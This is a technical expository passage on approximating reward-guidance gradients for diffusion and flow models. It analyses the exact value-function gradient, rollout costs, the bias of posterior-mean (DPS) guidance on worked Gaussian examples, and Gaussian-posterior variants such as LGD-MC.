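# Approximate reward gradients for steering diffusion and flow models, and how accurate they are

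## The exact guidance gradient and why it is rarely computed

Diffusion and flow models generate images, video, audio and molecules by turning random noise into a finished output over a few dozen small steps. Reward guidance adjusts those steps so that the outputs score higher on some function, called the reward. The reward might be a learned model of human preference, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, or the predicted binding strength of a drug molecule. The exact formula for adjusting each step requires the gradient of an average over all the finished outputs that the current unfinished state could still become. That gradient usually takes far more computation than generating the output. Practical methods therefore use approximations that take less computation, and they differ in where those approximations are inaccurate.

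### How the models generate

Take a finished output x_1, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, and a vector x_0 of independent Gaussian noise of the same size. For any time t between 0 and 1, mix the two:

x_t = (1 - t) x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 this is pure noise and at t = 1 it is data. Anything in between is a noisy state. Training draws many such mixtures and fits a neural network to predict the difference x_1 - x_0 from x_t and t alone, with squared error as the penalty. Many different pairs of noise and data pass through the same x_t, so no network can predict the difference correctly every time. Under squared error the best answer is the average over those pairs,

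b_t(x) = E[x_1 - x_0 | x_t = x],

which is the learned velocity. Generation draws fresh noise and follows the differential equation dx/dt = b_t(x) from t = 0 to t = 1, typically in 25 to 50 steps with one network call each. At every time along the way the states have the same distribution as the mixtures, so the endpoints follow the training data, up to the network's own errors and the coarseness of the steps. Diffusion models use other mixing weights, but the account carries over.

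Once the starting noise is fixed, this path is deterministic. An equivalent random process injects noise at every step and compensates in the drift:

dX = [b_t(X) + (sigma_t^2 / 2) grad log p_t(X)] dt + sigma_t dB

Here p_t is the density of noisy states at time t, B is Brownian motion and sigma_t sets how much noise is added. The score, grad log p_t, needs no second network because it equals (t b_t(x) - x)/(1 - t). Any choice of sigma_t gives the right distribution at each time. The memoryless schedule, sigma_t^2 = 2(1 - t)/t, also makes the final output independent of the starting noise and makes the outputs generated from a noisy state follow exactly the distribution that the mixtures imply.

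That distribution, of finished outputs x_1 consistent with the current x_t, is the posterior. Its average, the posterior mean, comes from a single network call:

D_t(x) = x + (1 - t) b_t(x)

The posterior mean can be a value that never occurs in the data. Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, -1 and +1, and the noisy state is 0. The posterior then puts half its weight on each value, so its mean is 0. For a very noisy image, the same averaging gives a blur. One way to draw a sample from the posterior is a rollout, which simulates the remaining steps of the random process from x_t to the end. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a second deterministic flow built from the same trained network can draw samples more efficiently than the random process, but it still takes several network calls per sample.

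### The target and the value function

Maximising a reward r outright would push a generator toward whatever odd output scores highest. The usual compromise looks for the distribution rho that maximises

E_rho[r(x_1)] - (1/lambda) KL(rho || p_1),

where p_1 is the model's own output distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under rho of log(rho/p_1). A larger lambda makes departures from the model cheaper. The solution takes a few lines, which Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, set out. Write f for the ratio rho/p_1. Up to the factor 1/lambda, the objective is the average of f (lambda r - log f) under p_1. Maximising it at each point, with the average of f held at 1, gives f proportional to exp(lambda r). The answer is the tilted distribution,

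p*(x_1) proportional to p_1(x_1) exp(lambda r(x_1)).

If one output scores one unit higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^lambda. An output that has zero probability under the original model still has zero probability after tilting, regardless of its score.

Steering has to act on noisy states, long before there is anything to score. The value function carries the reward back to them:

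V_t(x) = log E[exp(lambda r(x_1)) | x_t = x]

The average runs over the posterior. Noise the tilted distribution in the usual way and the density of its noisy states is proportional to p_t(x) exp(V_t(x)), so exp(V_t) measures how much more often a correctly steered sampler should pass through x than the unsteered one. Under the memoryless schedule the steered velocity follows:

b*_t(x) = b_t(x) + ((1 - t)/t) grad V_t(x)

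The random version of the sampler takes twice that correction. Probabilists call the construction Doob's h-transform, with h_t = exp(V_t), and the added term is exact guidance. (Papers vary in notation. Several fold lambda into r, some divide V_t by lambda, and many run time from data to noise.)

*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) expresses the same correction more concretely, as the shift of ((1 - t)^2/t) grad V_t that tilting causes in the posterior mean. The gradient therefore points from the plain average of the possible outcomes to their reward-weighted average. If every outcome has the same reward, the two averages are equal and the correction is zero.

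Control theory gives the same formula. Suppose a controller can push the random process in any way, but incurs a penalty equal to the squared size of the push, scaled by the noise level. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total penalty equals the KL divergence between steered and unsteered paths. The best value a controller can achieve from each state satisfies a nonlinear differential equation. Exponentiating the value makes the equation linear, and its solution is an average over *unsteered* rollouts, so we can work out how to steer without simulating the steered process.

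The formula depends on the memoryless schedule, which Dandapanthula and Boffi credit to *Adjoint Matching* (2024), a method for fine-tuning by stochastic control. Under other schedules the starting noise partly determines the output, so the noise distribution should be tilted too. The sampler still draws from the untilted Gaussian, which biases the output. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that this bias is largest when noise and output are strongly coupled, the extreme case being a deterministic flow, where the noise fully determines the output. For Gaussian data with a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that no schedule with leftover memory reaches the target, because the mean moves too little and the spread stays too wide. But the memoryless noise level grows without bound as t approaches 0, which makes sampling numerically difficult, so practitioners often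 choose another schedule and accept the bias.

Fine-tuning a model towards a reward requires the same gradient as steering it during generation. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* that the ideal velocity is identical for both. A steered sampler estimates grad V_t afresh at each step of each generation and then discards it. Fine-tuning uses grad V_t as a training target and stores the result in the network's weights. This is worthwhile when many generations use the same reward, but the training must be repeated for each new reward.

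### What the gradient costs

A rollout is a function. Feed it the noisy state x and a draw of random noise, and it returns an outcome. If the sampler and the reward are both differentiable, k rollouts with outcomes y_1, ..., y_k give an estimate of the gradient:

grad V_t(x) ≈ lambda × sum over i of w_i J_i^T grad r(y_i)

The weight w_i is exp(lambda r(y_i)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all k outcomes. The Jacobian J_i is the matrix of derivatives of outcome y_i with respect to x. The estimate converges to the exact gradient as k grows.

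Now count network calls. Let the outer sampler take 50 steps and draw 8 rollouts at each. A rollout launched at the beginning has 50 steps to run and one launched near the end has hardly any, so call it 25 on average:

50 × 8 × 25 = 10,000 calls

Producing the outcomes takes 10,000 model calls, compared with 50 for plain generation, so an image that took five seconds now takes about 17 minutes at the same speed. Computing the Jacobians then requires backpropagating from the reward through all 10,000 calls.

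Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results (activations) of each call it passes through. The best-known estimate of the memory this takes comes from work on fine-tuning. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, takes about 20 GB of GPU memory at a batch size of one, and that differentiating a reward through the whole sampling chain would take about 1 TB. *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure and gives the chain length as 50 steps.

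The terabyte figure is an extrapolation, 20 GB times 50, and the memory requirement can be reduced. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained only small added matrices in place of the full weights, which halved the requirement to about 500 GB. They then stored only a subset of the activations and recomputed the rest during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing, which reduced it to 15 GB. Full backpropagation therefore fits on a single GPU, with roughly double the processing per training step. Adjoint methods, which solve a further differential equation backward in time, also need only about as much memory as one network call. According to *Trajectory Stitching for Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-Based Models* (2026), they require additional backward solves and take longer to run.

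Both remedies save memory but take more time, which was already the main problem. With checkpointing, the steered generation above takes about 20,000 forward calls and 10,000 backward passes for one image. Fine-tuning avoids the nested loop if it backpropagates the reward gradient directly from the finished output to the weights, but *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) still estimates that with a 50-step sampler, each training iteration takes about 50 times as much computation as in ordinary flow training. Potaptchik and colleagues judge the memory and computation needed to differentiate through rollouts "prohibitive" for both steering and fine-tuning.

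Even with unlimited hardware, backpropagating through a long chain of steps can make the gradient numerically unreliable. Each step of size h multiplies the gradient by a matrix I + h (db/dx). *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) describes how the product of these matrices can amplify or shrink gradients exponentially with the number of steps. A factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 117 over 50 steps, and a factor of 0.9 to about 0.005. The early steps are affected most because their gradients pass through the most matrices.

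For some rewards no engineering will help: exact tilting is NP-hard even with certain quadratic rewards.

### A case with a known answer

The following problem is simple enough to solve on paper and is a useful test for every approximation. Let the data be one-dimensional with distribution N(0, 1), let the reward be r(x_1) = -(x_1 - a)^2 for a target point a, and set lambda = 1. This is the smallest instance of the Gaussian family that Dandapanthula and Boffi solve in general.

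The tilted density is proportional to exp(-x^2/2 - (x - a)^2). Completing the square gives

p* = N(2a/3, 1/3).

With a = 3, the unsteered outputs centre on 0 with standard deviation 1, and the correctly steered ones centre on 2 with standard deviation 0.58. The reward peaks at 3, but the target distribution centres below that because outputs near 3 are rare in the data. A sampler whose outputs centre on 3 has therefore overshot the target.

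For the guidance, note first that x_t has variance q = (1 - t)^2 + t^2. The posterior is Gaussian, with

- mean D = t x / q
- derivative of that mean D' = t / q
- variance s^2 = (1 - t)^2 / q

Averaging exp(-lambda (x_1 - a)^2) over this posterior is a standard Gaussian integral, and its logarithm is

V_t(x) = -lambda (D - a)^2 / (1 + 2 lambda s^2) - (1/2) log(1 + 2 lambda s^2).

The second term does not depend on x. Differentiating the first gives

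grad V_t(x) = -2 lambda D' (D - a) / (1 + 2 lambda s^2).

The numerator is the slope of the reward at D times the rate at which D changes with x, which is what one would write down without considering the posterior. The denominator accounts for the spread of the outcomes. When they are widely spread, some already lie near a, and the exponential average gives those a large weight, so moving the state gains less than one would expect from the distance between D and a.

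| t | D' | s^2 | 1 + 2 s^2 | grad V_t | Added velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 2.88 | 0.20 (a - D) | 0.82 (a - D) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 (a - D) | 1.00 (a - D) |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 2.11 (a - D) | 0.53 (a - D) |

The last column multiplies the gradient by (1 - t)/t. As t approaches 0, the multiplier goes to infinity and the gradient goes to zero, but their product tends to 2a/3. The unsteered velocity at t = 0 is -x, so the steered sampler starts with velocity 2a/3 - x, which points toward the mean of the tilted distribution.

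### Where an approximation can enter

The sum over rollouts contains everything that a cheaper method can change.

A method can change the outcomes y_i, which should come from the posterior. It may put all the weight on the posterior mean, draw from a Gaussian around that mean, or follow the deterministic path to its single endpoint. *Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods use the posterior mean, since it comes with the network call the sampler makes anyway. In the Gaussian example, this means setting s^2 = 0, which removes the denominator. The push at a given state is then 2.88 times as strong as it should be at t = 0.2, and 1.12 times as strong at t = 0.8. A developer can instead train a separate network in advance, such as a Meta Flow Map, that draws posterior samples in one call.

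A method can score a good outcome and still replace the outcome's derivative, the Jacobian, with a constant, which removes the backward pass through the generator. This discards directional information as well as scale. In the notation here, the derivative of the posterior mean equals t/(1 - t)^2 times the posterior covariance, an identity that Kim uses throughout. Multiplying by the Jacobian therefore turns the reward's gradient toward the directions in which plausible outcomes differ from one another. In one dimension, the constant can only get the size wrong. A constant of 1 in place of D' is more than three times too large at t = 0.2, exactly right at t = 0.5, and slightly too small at t = 0.8.

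Using a finite number of samples, k, adds random error to the estimate. It also adds bias, because the logarithm of an average over a few samples does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true mean. Takakura and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to estimating exact guidance. With k = 1, the single weight w_1 is always 1, whatever the outcome's score, so the estimate includes no comparison between good and bad outcomes.

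The remaining choice is how much of the rollout to differentiate. J_i is a product with one factor for each inner step, and an implementation can run the whole rollout forward but backpropagate through only the last few steps. This truncation saves memory and shortens the unstable product, but Ren and colleagues prove that it biases the gradient.

The effect of a wrong posterior depends heavily on when it is used. Kim shows that the errors of the common estimators are posterior covariances, so they grow with the uncertainty about the finished output, which is greatest at high noise. In the Gaussian example, the posterior variance is 0.94 at t = 0.2 and 0.06 at t = 0.8. These estimators are therefore least accurate early in sampling, when the coarse structure of the output is not yet fixed and steering could change the most.

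## Scoring the average predicted outcome

Most methods that steer toward a reward run no rollouts at all. They score the posterior mean D_t(x) as though it were a finished output, and treat the result as the value function:

V_t(x) ≈ lambda r(D_t(x))

Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that methods which resample or search among partly generated outputs usually rank them by the same estimate. Its errors therefore affect these methods as well as gradient guidance.

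### One step of the algorithm

At each generation step, the sampler does four things:

1. It calls the network at the noisy state x to get the velocity b_t(x), and computes D = x + (1 - t) b_t(x).
2. It feeds D to the reward function and gets r(D).
3. It backpropagates from the reward through D and that one network call to x. The result is lambda J^T grad r(D), where J is the Jacobian of D with respect to x.
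4. It multiplies this gradient by (1 - t)/t, adds it to the velocity and takes the step.

Over 50 steps, this takes 50 forward calls and 50 backward passes. The estimate with eight rollouts per step took 10,000 of each. Memory only has to hold one call's activations. Even so, *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that the backward pass can significantly increase the time and memory that sampling takes.

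Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, introduced the substitution for inverse problems, where the task is to recover an output x_1 from a measurement y = A(x_1) + n. The operator A might blur a photograph, shrink it or mask part of it, and n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma. By Bayes' rule, the plausible originals follow a distribution proportional to

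p_1(x_1) exp(-||y - A(x_1)||^2 / (2 sigma^2)).

This is a tilted distribution. The reward is minus the squared mismatch and lambda is 1/(2 sigma^2), so a precise measurement acts like a strong reward. Up to a constant factor, exp(V_t(x)) is the likelihood p(y | x_t = x). Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) replaces it with p(y | x_1 = D_t(x)). (The posterior in the method's name is the distribution of x_1 given y. Elsewhere in the discussion the word means the distribution of x_1 given x_t.)

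Earlier solvers mostly alternated ordinary generation steps with projections onto the outputs that match y. According to Chung and colleagues, projection fails when A is nonlinear, and also when the measurement is noisy, because it tends to amplify the noise. DPS only requires A to be differentiable. Chung and colleagues applied it to Fourier phase retrieval and non-uniform deblurring, as well as inpainting and super-resolution.

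In practice, users tune the strength of the push by trial instead of setting it from sigma. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write the update so that each step subtracts a tuned constant, zeta, times the gradient of the unsquared mismatch ||A(D) - y||. Tuning zeta can correct a push that is too strong on average, but not one that is three times too strong early in sampling and about right at the end.

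Two methods from 2023, Universal Guidance and FreeDoM, extended the idea from measurements to other differentiable scores, such as the output of a face-recognition network. TFG, a framework from 2024, treats DPS and several related methods as different settings of one algorithm. Because people now use "DPS" for the whole family, *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) relabels the original method C-DPS. New methods still start from the same substitution. For example, *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to steer an image generator toward pictures that contain everything in the prompt.

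### Two approximations in one formula

Replacing V_t(x) with lambda r(D) combines two separate approximations. The value function is the logarithm of an exponential average, which has a standard expansion:

log E[exp(lambda r)] = lambda E[r] + (lambda^2 / 2) Var[r] + higher terms

All averages here are over the posterior. Keeping only lambda E[r] drops the variance of the reward, which affects how strongly the tilted distribution favours a noisy state. Suppose one noisy state leads to outcomes that all score 5, and another leads equally often to outcomes that score 0 and 10. Both states have an average score of 5, but the tilted distribution favours the second, because tilting gives most of the weight to the 10s.

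Computing E[r] would still require samples of the outcomes, so the formula also replaces the average score with the score of the average. A Taylor expansion around D gives the difference:

E[r(x_1)] = r(D) + (1/2) trace(H Sigma) + higher terms

H is the reward's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) at D, and Sigma is the posterior covariance. The dropped term is large when the reward curves sharply over the range of plausible outcomes. Jain and colleagues describe the approximation as the same two steps, as do Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*.

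The dropped terms can have opposite signs. The variance is never negative, so lambda E[r] is never above the true value. Near a peak of the reward the curvature is negative, so r(D) is above E[r]. The errors then partly cancel in the value, but they may not cancel in its gradient, which is all that steering uses, because a dropped term affects the gradient only through how it changes with x.

### A reward whose variance matters

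In the running example, with data N(0, 1) and reward -(x_1 - a)^2, the posterior is Gaussian with mean D and variance s^2. The average reward is -(D - a)^2 - s^2, so scoring D overestimates it by s^2. Because s^2 is the same at every x, its gradient is zero, and scoring the average adds no error to the guidance here. All of the error comes from dropping the reward's variance and the higher terms.

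As the previous section showed, the approximate gradient lacks the exact gradient's denominator, so it is too large by a factor of 1 + 2 lambda s^2.

The obvious repair is to put the variance term back. The reward's variance is 4 s^2 (D - a)^2 + 2 s^4, and including it multiplies the approximate push by 1 - 2 lambda s^2. The correct multiplier is 1/(1 + 2 lambda s^2). With lambda = 1, the values are:

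| t | s^2 | Push too strong by | Correct multiplier | Multiplier with variance term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 | -1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 2.88 | 0.35 | -0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The correction works well late in sampling, but early on it reverses the direction of the reward gradient, because the expansion converges only when 2 lambda s^2 is below 1. A stronger reward makes the gradient less accurate with or without the correction. At lambda = 10, the uncorrected gradient is already 11 times too large at t = 0.5.

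These errors add up. With a = 3, a deterministic sampler that follows the approximate push at every step produces samples centred on 3.2, past the peak of the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The tilted distribution is centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

### A reward that is flat wherever there are data

In the opposite case, the data are only at -1 and +1, equally common, and the reward is -(x^2 - 1)^2. Both possible outputs score 0, so the reward has no variance over the posterior, V_t is 0 at every noisy state, and exact guidance is zero.

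The posterior mean, however, can lie anywhere between -1 and +1. In this example it equals tanh(t x / (1 - t)^2), so at t = 0.5 the state x = 0.27 has D = 0.5. No output can take that value. The reward formula still returns a score there, -0.56, and a slope:

r'(D) = 4 D (1 - D^2) = 4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.5

The Jacobian at this state is also 1.5, so the approximation adds a push of 2.25 lambda toward +1, when the correct push is zero. This error comes entirely from scoring the average outcome. Adding the curvature term would raise the estimated reward from -0.56 to -0.19, two-thirds of the way to the true average of 0.

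When -1 and +1 are equally common, the false pushes are symmetric and half the samples still end at each value. When +1 is four times as common as -1, every sample starts with a posterior mean of 0.6, so the approximation pushes every sample toward +1 from the first step. Under a deterministic sampler, steering then raises the share of outputs at +1 above its original 80%, even though both outputs have the same reward.

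Classifier-based rewards can produce the same distortion. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) shows this for a mixture of two Gaussians, one per class. DPS overestimates the probability of a class given the noisy state when the true value is above one half, and underestimates it when the true value is below one half. For example, if three-quarters of the posterior lies near +1 and the rest near -1, the posterior mean D is 0.5. A sharp classifier will assign that point to the +1 class with near certainty, although the correct probability is 75%.

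For an image generator, the equivalent of D = 0.5 is a blur of several different pictures. A reward model trained on sharp images hasn't been trained to score such a blur, so the gradient of its score there may be only weakly related to which of the pictures it would score highest.

### When the approximation is accurate

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the formula is exact if the posterior is a single point, because the average outcome is then the only outcome. Late in sampling, the posterior is usually close to a single point, unless the noisy state lies on the boundary between two modes.

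A linear reward r(x_1) = c · x_1 has no curvature, so the score of the average equals the average score. If the posterior is also Gaussian, then

V_t(x) = lambda c · D + (lambda^2 / 2) c^T Sigma c.

For Gaussian data, Sigma depends only on time, so the estimated value is wrong by a constant but its gradient is exact. For other data, Sigma changes with x, and even a linear reward can give a biased gradient.

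Weak steering reduces the relative error from dropping the variance, but not the relative error from scoring the average. The variance term scales with lambda^2 and the guidance with lambda, so the first relative error vanishes as lambda goes to zero. The error from scoring the average scales with lambda, like the guidance, so its relative size does not vanish. In the example with data at -1 and +1, a small lambda makes the false push smaller, but the correct push is still zero.

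In inverse problems, lambda = 1/(2 sigma^2), where sigma is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, so the excess factor in the Gaussian case is 1 + s^2/sigma^2. This factor stays near 1 if the measurement is noisier than the model's uncertainty about the output, and becomes very large if the measurement is precise. The numerical tests in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* fit this pattern. With a linear measurement, the approximation works very well at large noise. At small noise, the spread of the samples collapses in the directions that the measurement constrains, and later sampling steps do not restore it.

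Yu and colleagues bound how far the final distribution can be from the intended one. The part of their bound that comes from this approximation shrinks when exp(r) has little curvature, when the posterior is narrow and when the predicted output already scores well. With several rewards, another part grows as their gradients become less aligned. In a robot-manipulation task, adding a learned correction where the gradients conflict raised the success rate from 9% to 61%.

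### Why a linear measurement is not enough

Some papers make a stronger claim. The Jensen gap is the difference between the average of a function and the function of the average, which here are p(y | x_t) and p(y | x_1 = D). In *A Score-Based Generative Solver for PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems with Complex Priors*, Hong, Bansal and Veroy (2024) state that this gap is zero if y depends linearly on x_1 and the noising process is Gaussian.

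The claim confuses the measurement with its likelihood. For a linear operator, the average of A x_1 is indeed A D. But the likelihood depends on the squared distance between A x_1 and y, and averaging that gives

E||y - A x_1||^2 = ||y - A D||^2 + trace(A Sigma A^T).

Even when the measurement is linear, the log-likelihood is quadratic in x_1. When the posterior is Gaussian, the exact likelihood p(y | x_t) is a Gaussian centred on A D with covariance sigma^2 I + A Sigma A^T. DPS uses the same centre but covariance sigma^2 I, so it matches the exact likelihood only if the posterior has no spread in the directions that A measures. In the running example, the measurement is x_1 itself, which is linear, and the push is still up to three times too strong.

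Hong and colleagues ran into a related problem when inferring the stiffness of an elastic material from its deformation. With the theoretical weight of 1/sigma^2 on the measurement term, sampling could diverge, so they switched to a weight that starts close to zero and rises to 1/sigma^2 as the noise disappears. They attribute the divergence to a mismatched starting distribution and to the neural network they used in place of the physics simulator, which predicts poorly on noise-like inputs. The missing covariance is another reason to expect problems with the theoretical weight. In the one-dimensional Gaussian case, the correct weight is 1/(sigma^2 + s^2), which is also small at first and rises to 1/sigma^2.

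### What the published bound covers

Chung and colleagues support DPS with a theorem that bounds the Jensen gap:

|p(y | x_t) - p(y | x_1 = D)| ≤ (d / sqrt(2 pi sigma^2)) exp(-1/(2 sigma^2)) × G × m_1

Here d is the dimension, G is the largest norm of the derivative of A, and m_1 is the average distance between the possible outcomes and their mean. The reasoning follows a general method from *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017), which relates the gap to how widely a random variable spreads around its mean. If a function changes by at most M per unit of distance, its average differs from its value at the mean by at most M times the average distance to the mean.

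That argument is sound, but the constant in the theorem cannot be correct for small sigma. As sigma goes to zero, exp(-1/(2 sigma^2)) shrinks much faster than 1/sigma grows, so the bound goes to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reuse the formula in *DGSolver*, an image restoration system, and conclude that the error vanishes for very precise measurements. As a counterexample, suppose the posterior is N(0, 1), A is the identity, y = 0 and sigma = 0.1. The exact likelihood is 0.40 and the approximate one is 3.99, a gap of 3.59, but the formula allows a gap of only about 6 × 10^-22. Using the steepest slope of a one-dimensional Gaussian density, 0.24/sigma^2, as the constant makes the bound grow as the measurement becomes more precise.

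Even with the right constant, the theorem would bound only the error in the likelihood, whereas guidance uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. Two functions can be close in value and have very different slopes, and the gradient of the logarithm also divides the slope by the likelihood, which may be tiny. If the measurement in the same case is y = 3, the exact likelihood is 0.0046 and the approximate one is practically zero, so the Jensen gap is under 0.005. But the exact push on D is 2.97 and the approximate push is 300, which is 101 times too strong.

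### Does DPS sample or maximise?

Measurements on trained networks confirm that prediction is hardest at high noise. Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 100 time steps on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and compared its one-step predictions with the true data. They found the predictions fairly accurate near the end of sampling and described them as random near the beginning. Part of this increase in error is unavoidable because, at pure noise, the correct posterior mean is the average of the whole dataset for every state. Even a perfect network would therefore miss the individual data points by the full spread of the data. Random or constant predictions are of little use for steering because they give almost no information about which early states lead to good outputs.

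Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) show in *ReGuidance* that DPS fails to sample from the tilted distribution even with exact scores, standard Gaussian data and the identity as the measurement, so the bias does not require network errors or complicated data. Their setting is the running example in any number of dimensions, with a measured value y in place of a.

Xu and colleagues tested DPS on a realistic task, enlarging photographs by a factor of eight to 512 × 512 pixels. They measured how close it came to StableSR, a network trained specifically for super-resolution, which they treated as a good approximation of the correct guided score. They tried four values of the step size zeta and judged image quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means better images. The smallest step size, 0.05, gave an FID of 131.0, and the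 largest, 4.8, gave 58.5.

DPS worked only at the largest step size, where its guided score was further from StableSR's than the model's unguided score was. A true score also averages to zero over its own distribution. At the first sampling step, the absolute average was about 0.4 for both StableSR and the unguided model, and 5.86 for DPS at the largest step size.

DPS also produced nearly identical outputs for the same measurement, with an average standard deviation per pixel of 0.045 over 50 samples. The paper reports 0.3939 for StableSR, but another table lists the same number as StableSR's average score, so one of the two may be a copying error. StableSR's sample images do vary much more than those from DPS.

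From these results Xu and colleagues conclude that DPS behaves less like a sampler and more like a procedure that looks for the single most probable output at each step, given the measurement. They then wrote an algorithm, DMAP, that does this deliberately. At each generation step it takes several gradient steps toward the measurement, and after each one it moves the state back to the distance from the predicted mean that Gaussian noise would normally produce. DMAP improved every quality measure in their three restoration tasks, even when they removed generation steps to keep the running time about the same. If DPS worked by approximating the guided score, this change should have made the results worse.

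The evidence is strong that the tuned algorithm does not sample correctly, but weaker on why, because two causes act together. The substitution makes the output too narrow even without tuning, as the Gaussian example shows. Users then pick a step size for image quality, which favours larger pushes and narrows the output further. "Maximiser" also describes the spread of the outputs better than their location. In the running example, the most probable output under the tilted distribution is 2, but the approximate sampler centres on 3.2, so it gives the reward more weight than a correct maximiser would.

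### Why it remains useful

Someone restoring a damaged photograph usually wants one good picture and has little use for a correct spread of alternatives. By that standard DPS does well, and Karan and colleagues, who prove that it is biased, also remark on its "surprising effectiveness in practice". Xu and colleagues provide a comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, all with Stable Diffusion 2.0 as the base model:

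| Method | Seconds per image | FID, 8× enlargement | FID, Gaussian blur | FID, nonlinear blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 162 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| FreeDoM | 195 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.0 |
| DMAP, similar running time | 172 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| DMAP, full length | 517 | 39.6 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| DPS plus a small trained network | 214 | 44.6 | 23.4 | 40.3 |

The small network in the last row was trained on only 100 images in eight GPU-hours, and the time listed there includes a share of that training. On its own, the network did worse than DPS at enlargement, with an FID of 85.6. When the two are combined, the network uses the measurement to make a rough guess, and the DPS gradient corrects it. This suggests that posterior-mean guidance is more reliable as a correction than as the only source of information about the measurement.

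*DGSolver* provides further evidence for this. Its network already takes the damaged image as input, which leaves less uncertainty about the result. Wang and colleagues measured restoration by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. With their simplest solver, adding posterior-mean guidance raised the average PSNR over five tasks from 30.70 to 31.01 dB, equivalent to about 7% less squared error. With a more accurate solver, the average rose less, from 31.20 to 31.36 dB.

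The method does worse when the measurement leaves much of the output undetermined. Karan and colleagues report that leading solvers in this family handle faces well, since faces vary in relatively few ways. On more varied data, the solvers fail once the masked box spans more than about half of the image's height and width, or about a quarter of its area. The outputs still match the visible pixels, so their reward is high, but they look unrealistic.

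The proposed remedy changes only the noise that DPS starts from. It takes a candidate restoration from any solver, runs the unguided deterministic flow backward to find the noise that would have produced it, and runs DPS forward from that noise. For certain mixtures of Gaussians, Karan and colleagues prove that this raises the reward and moves the output closer to a mode of the data. Their guarantee concerns the quality of a single output, and they do not claim that the outputs follow the tilted distribution.

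For linear measurements, newer samplers avoid the substitution and do better. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) presents a sampler that splits the output into directions according to how strongly the measurement constrains each one. It uses a suitably noised copy of the data in directions where the measurement is reliable and relies on the model in the others. In most tasks, it beat existing diffusion-based samplers on at least three of four metrics.

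That approach needs a linear operator, which a learned reward does not provide. For general rewards, scoring the posterior mean is still a common starting point. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, Dutta and colleagues' TILT raised a human-preference score from 5.50 with ordinary prompting to 6.12, and a text-agreement score from 0.39 to 0.52. TILT also omits the Jacobian and changes only the first few of 50 steps, so these gains do not measure the effect of the posterior-mean substitution alone. The posterior mean is least informative in those first steps, so a guidance term can improve images without being close to the exact gradient.

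## Replacing the posterior with a Gaussian

Scoring the posterior mean treats the finished output as already settled. The natural repair is to keep the posterior mean D, which the sampler computes anyway, and put some spread around it:

x_1 given x_t = x ≈ N(D_t(x), R)

The designer chooses the covariance matrix R, and setting R = 0 recovers posterior-mean guidance (DPS). For any other R, the average inside the value function is taken over a Gaussian. This average sometimes has a closed form, and otherwise it can be estimated by drawing Gaussian samples and evaluating the reward on each. Neither case requires rollouts. How well the approximation works depends on R and on how close the true posterior is to a Gaussian.

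### A spread set by hand

Song et al. (2023), in *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation*, introduced a version for general differentiable rewards, LGD-MC (the MC stands for Monte Carlo). It uses R = v I, the same variance v in every direction, and Potaptchik and colleagues note that the user picks v manually. At each generation step the sampler draws n noise vectors e_i from N(0, I), forms y_i = D + sqrt(v) e_i, and differentiates

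log[(1/n) sum over i of exp(lambda r(y_i))].

All the y_i have the same Jacobian J with respect to x as D does. The gradient is therefore lambda J^T times a weighted average of the reward's gradients at the y_i, with weights proportional to exp(lambda r(y_i)). Each step still takes only one forward and one backward pass through the generator, but n of each through the reward model. Song et al. used the method for super-resolution and for text- and label-conditional image generation. They also used it to steer a motion generator so that the motions followed set paths and avoided obstacles.

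In the running example, with data N(0, 1) and reward -(x_1 - a)^2, many samples give

grad V_t(x) ≈ -2 lambda D' (D - a) / (1 + 2 lambda v).

This is the exact formula with v in place of the true posterior variance s^2, so v = s^2 recovers exact guidance. The table shows the effect of other choices of v for lambda = 1 and a = 3. The last two columns describe the outputs of a deterministic sampler that uses the same v throughout.

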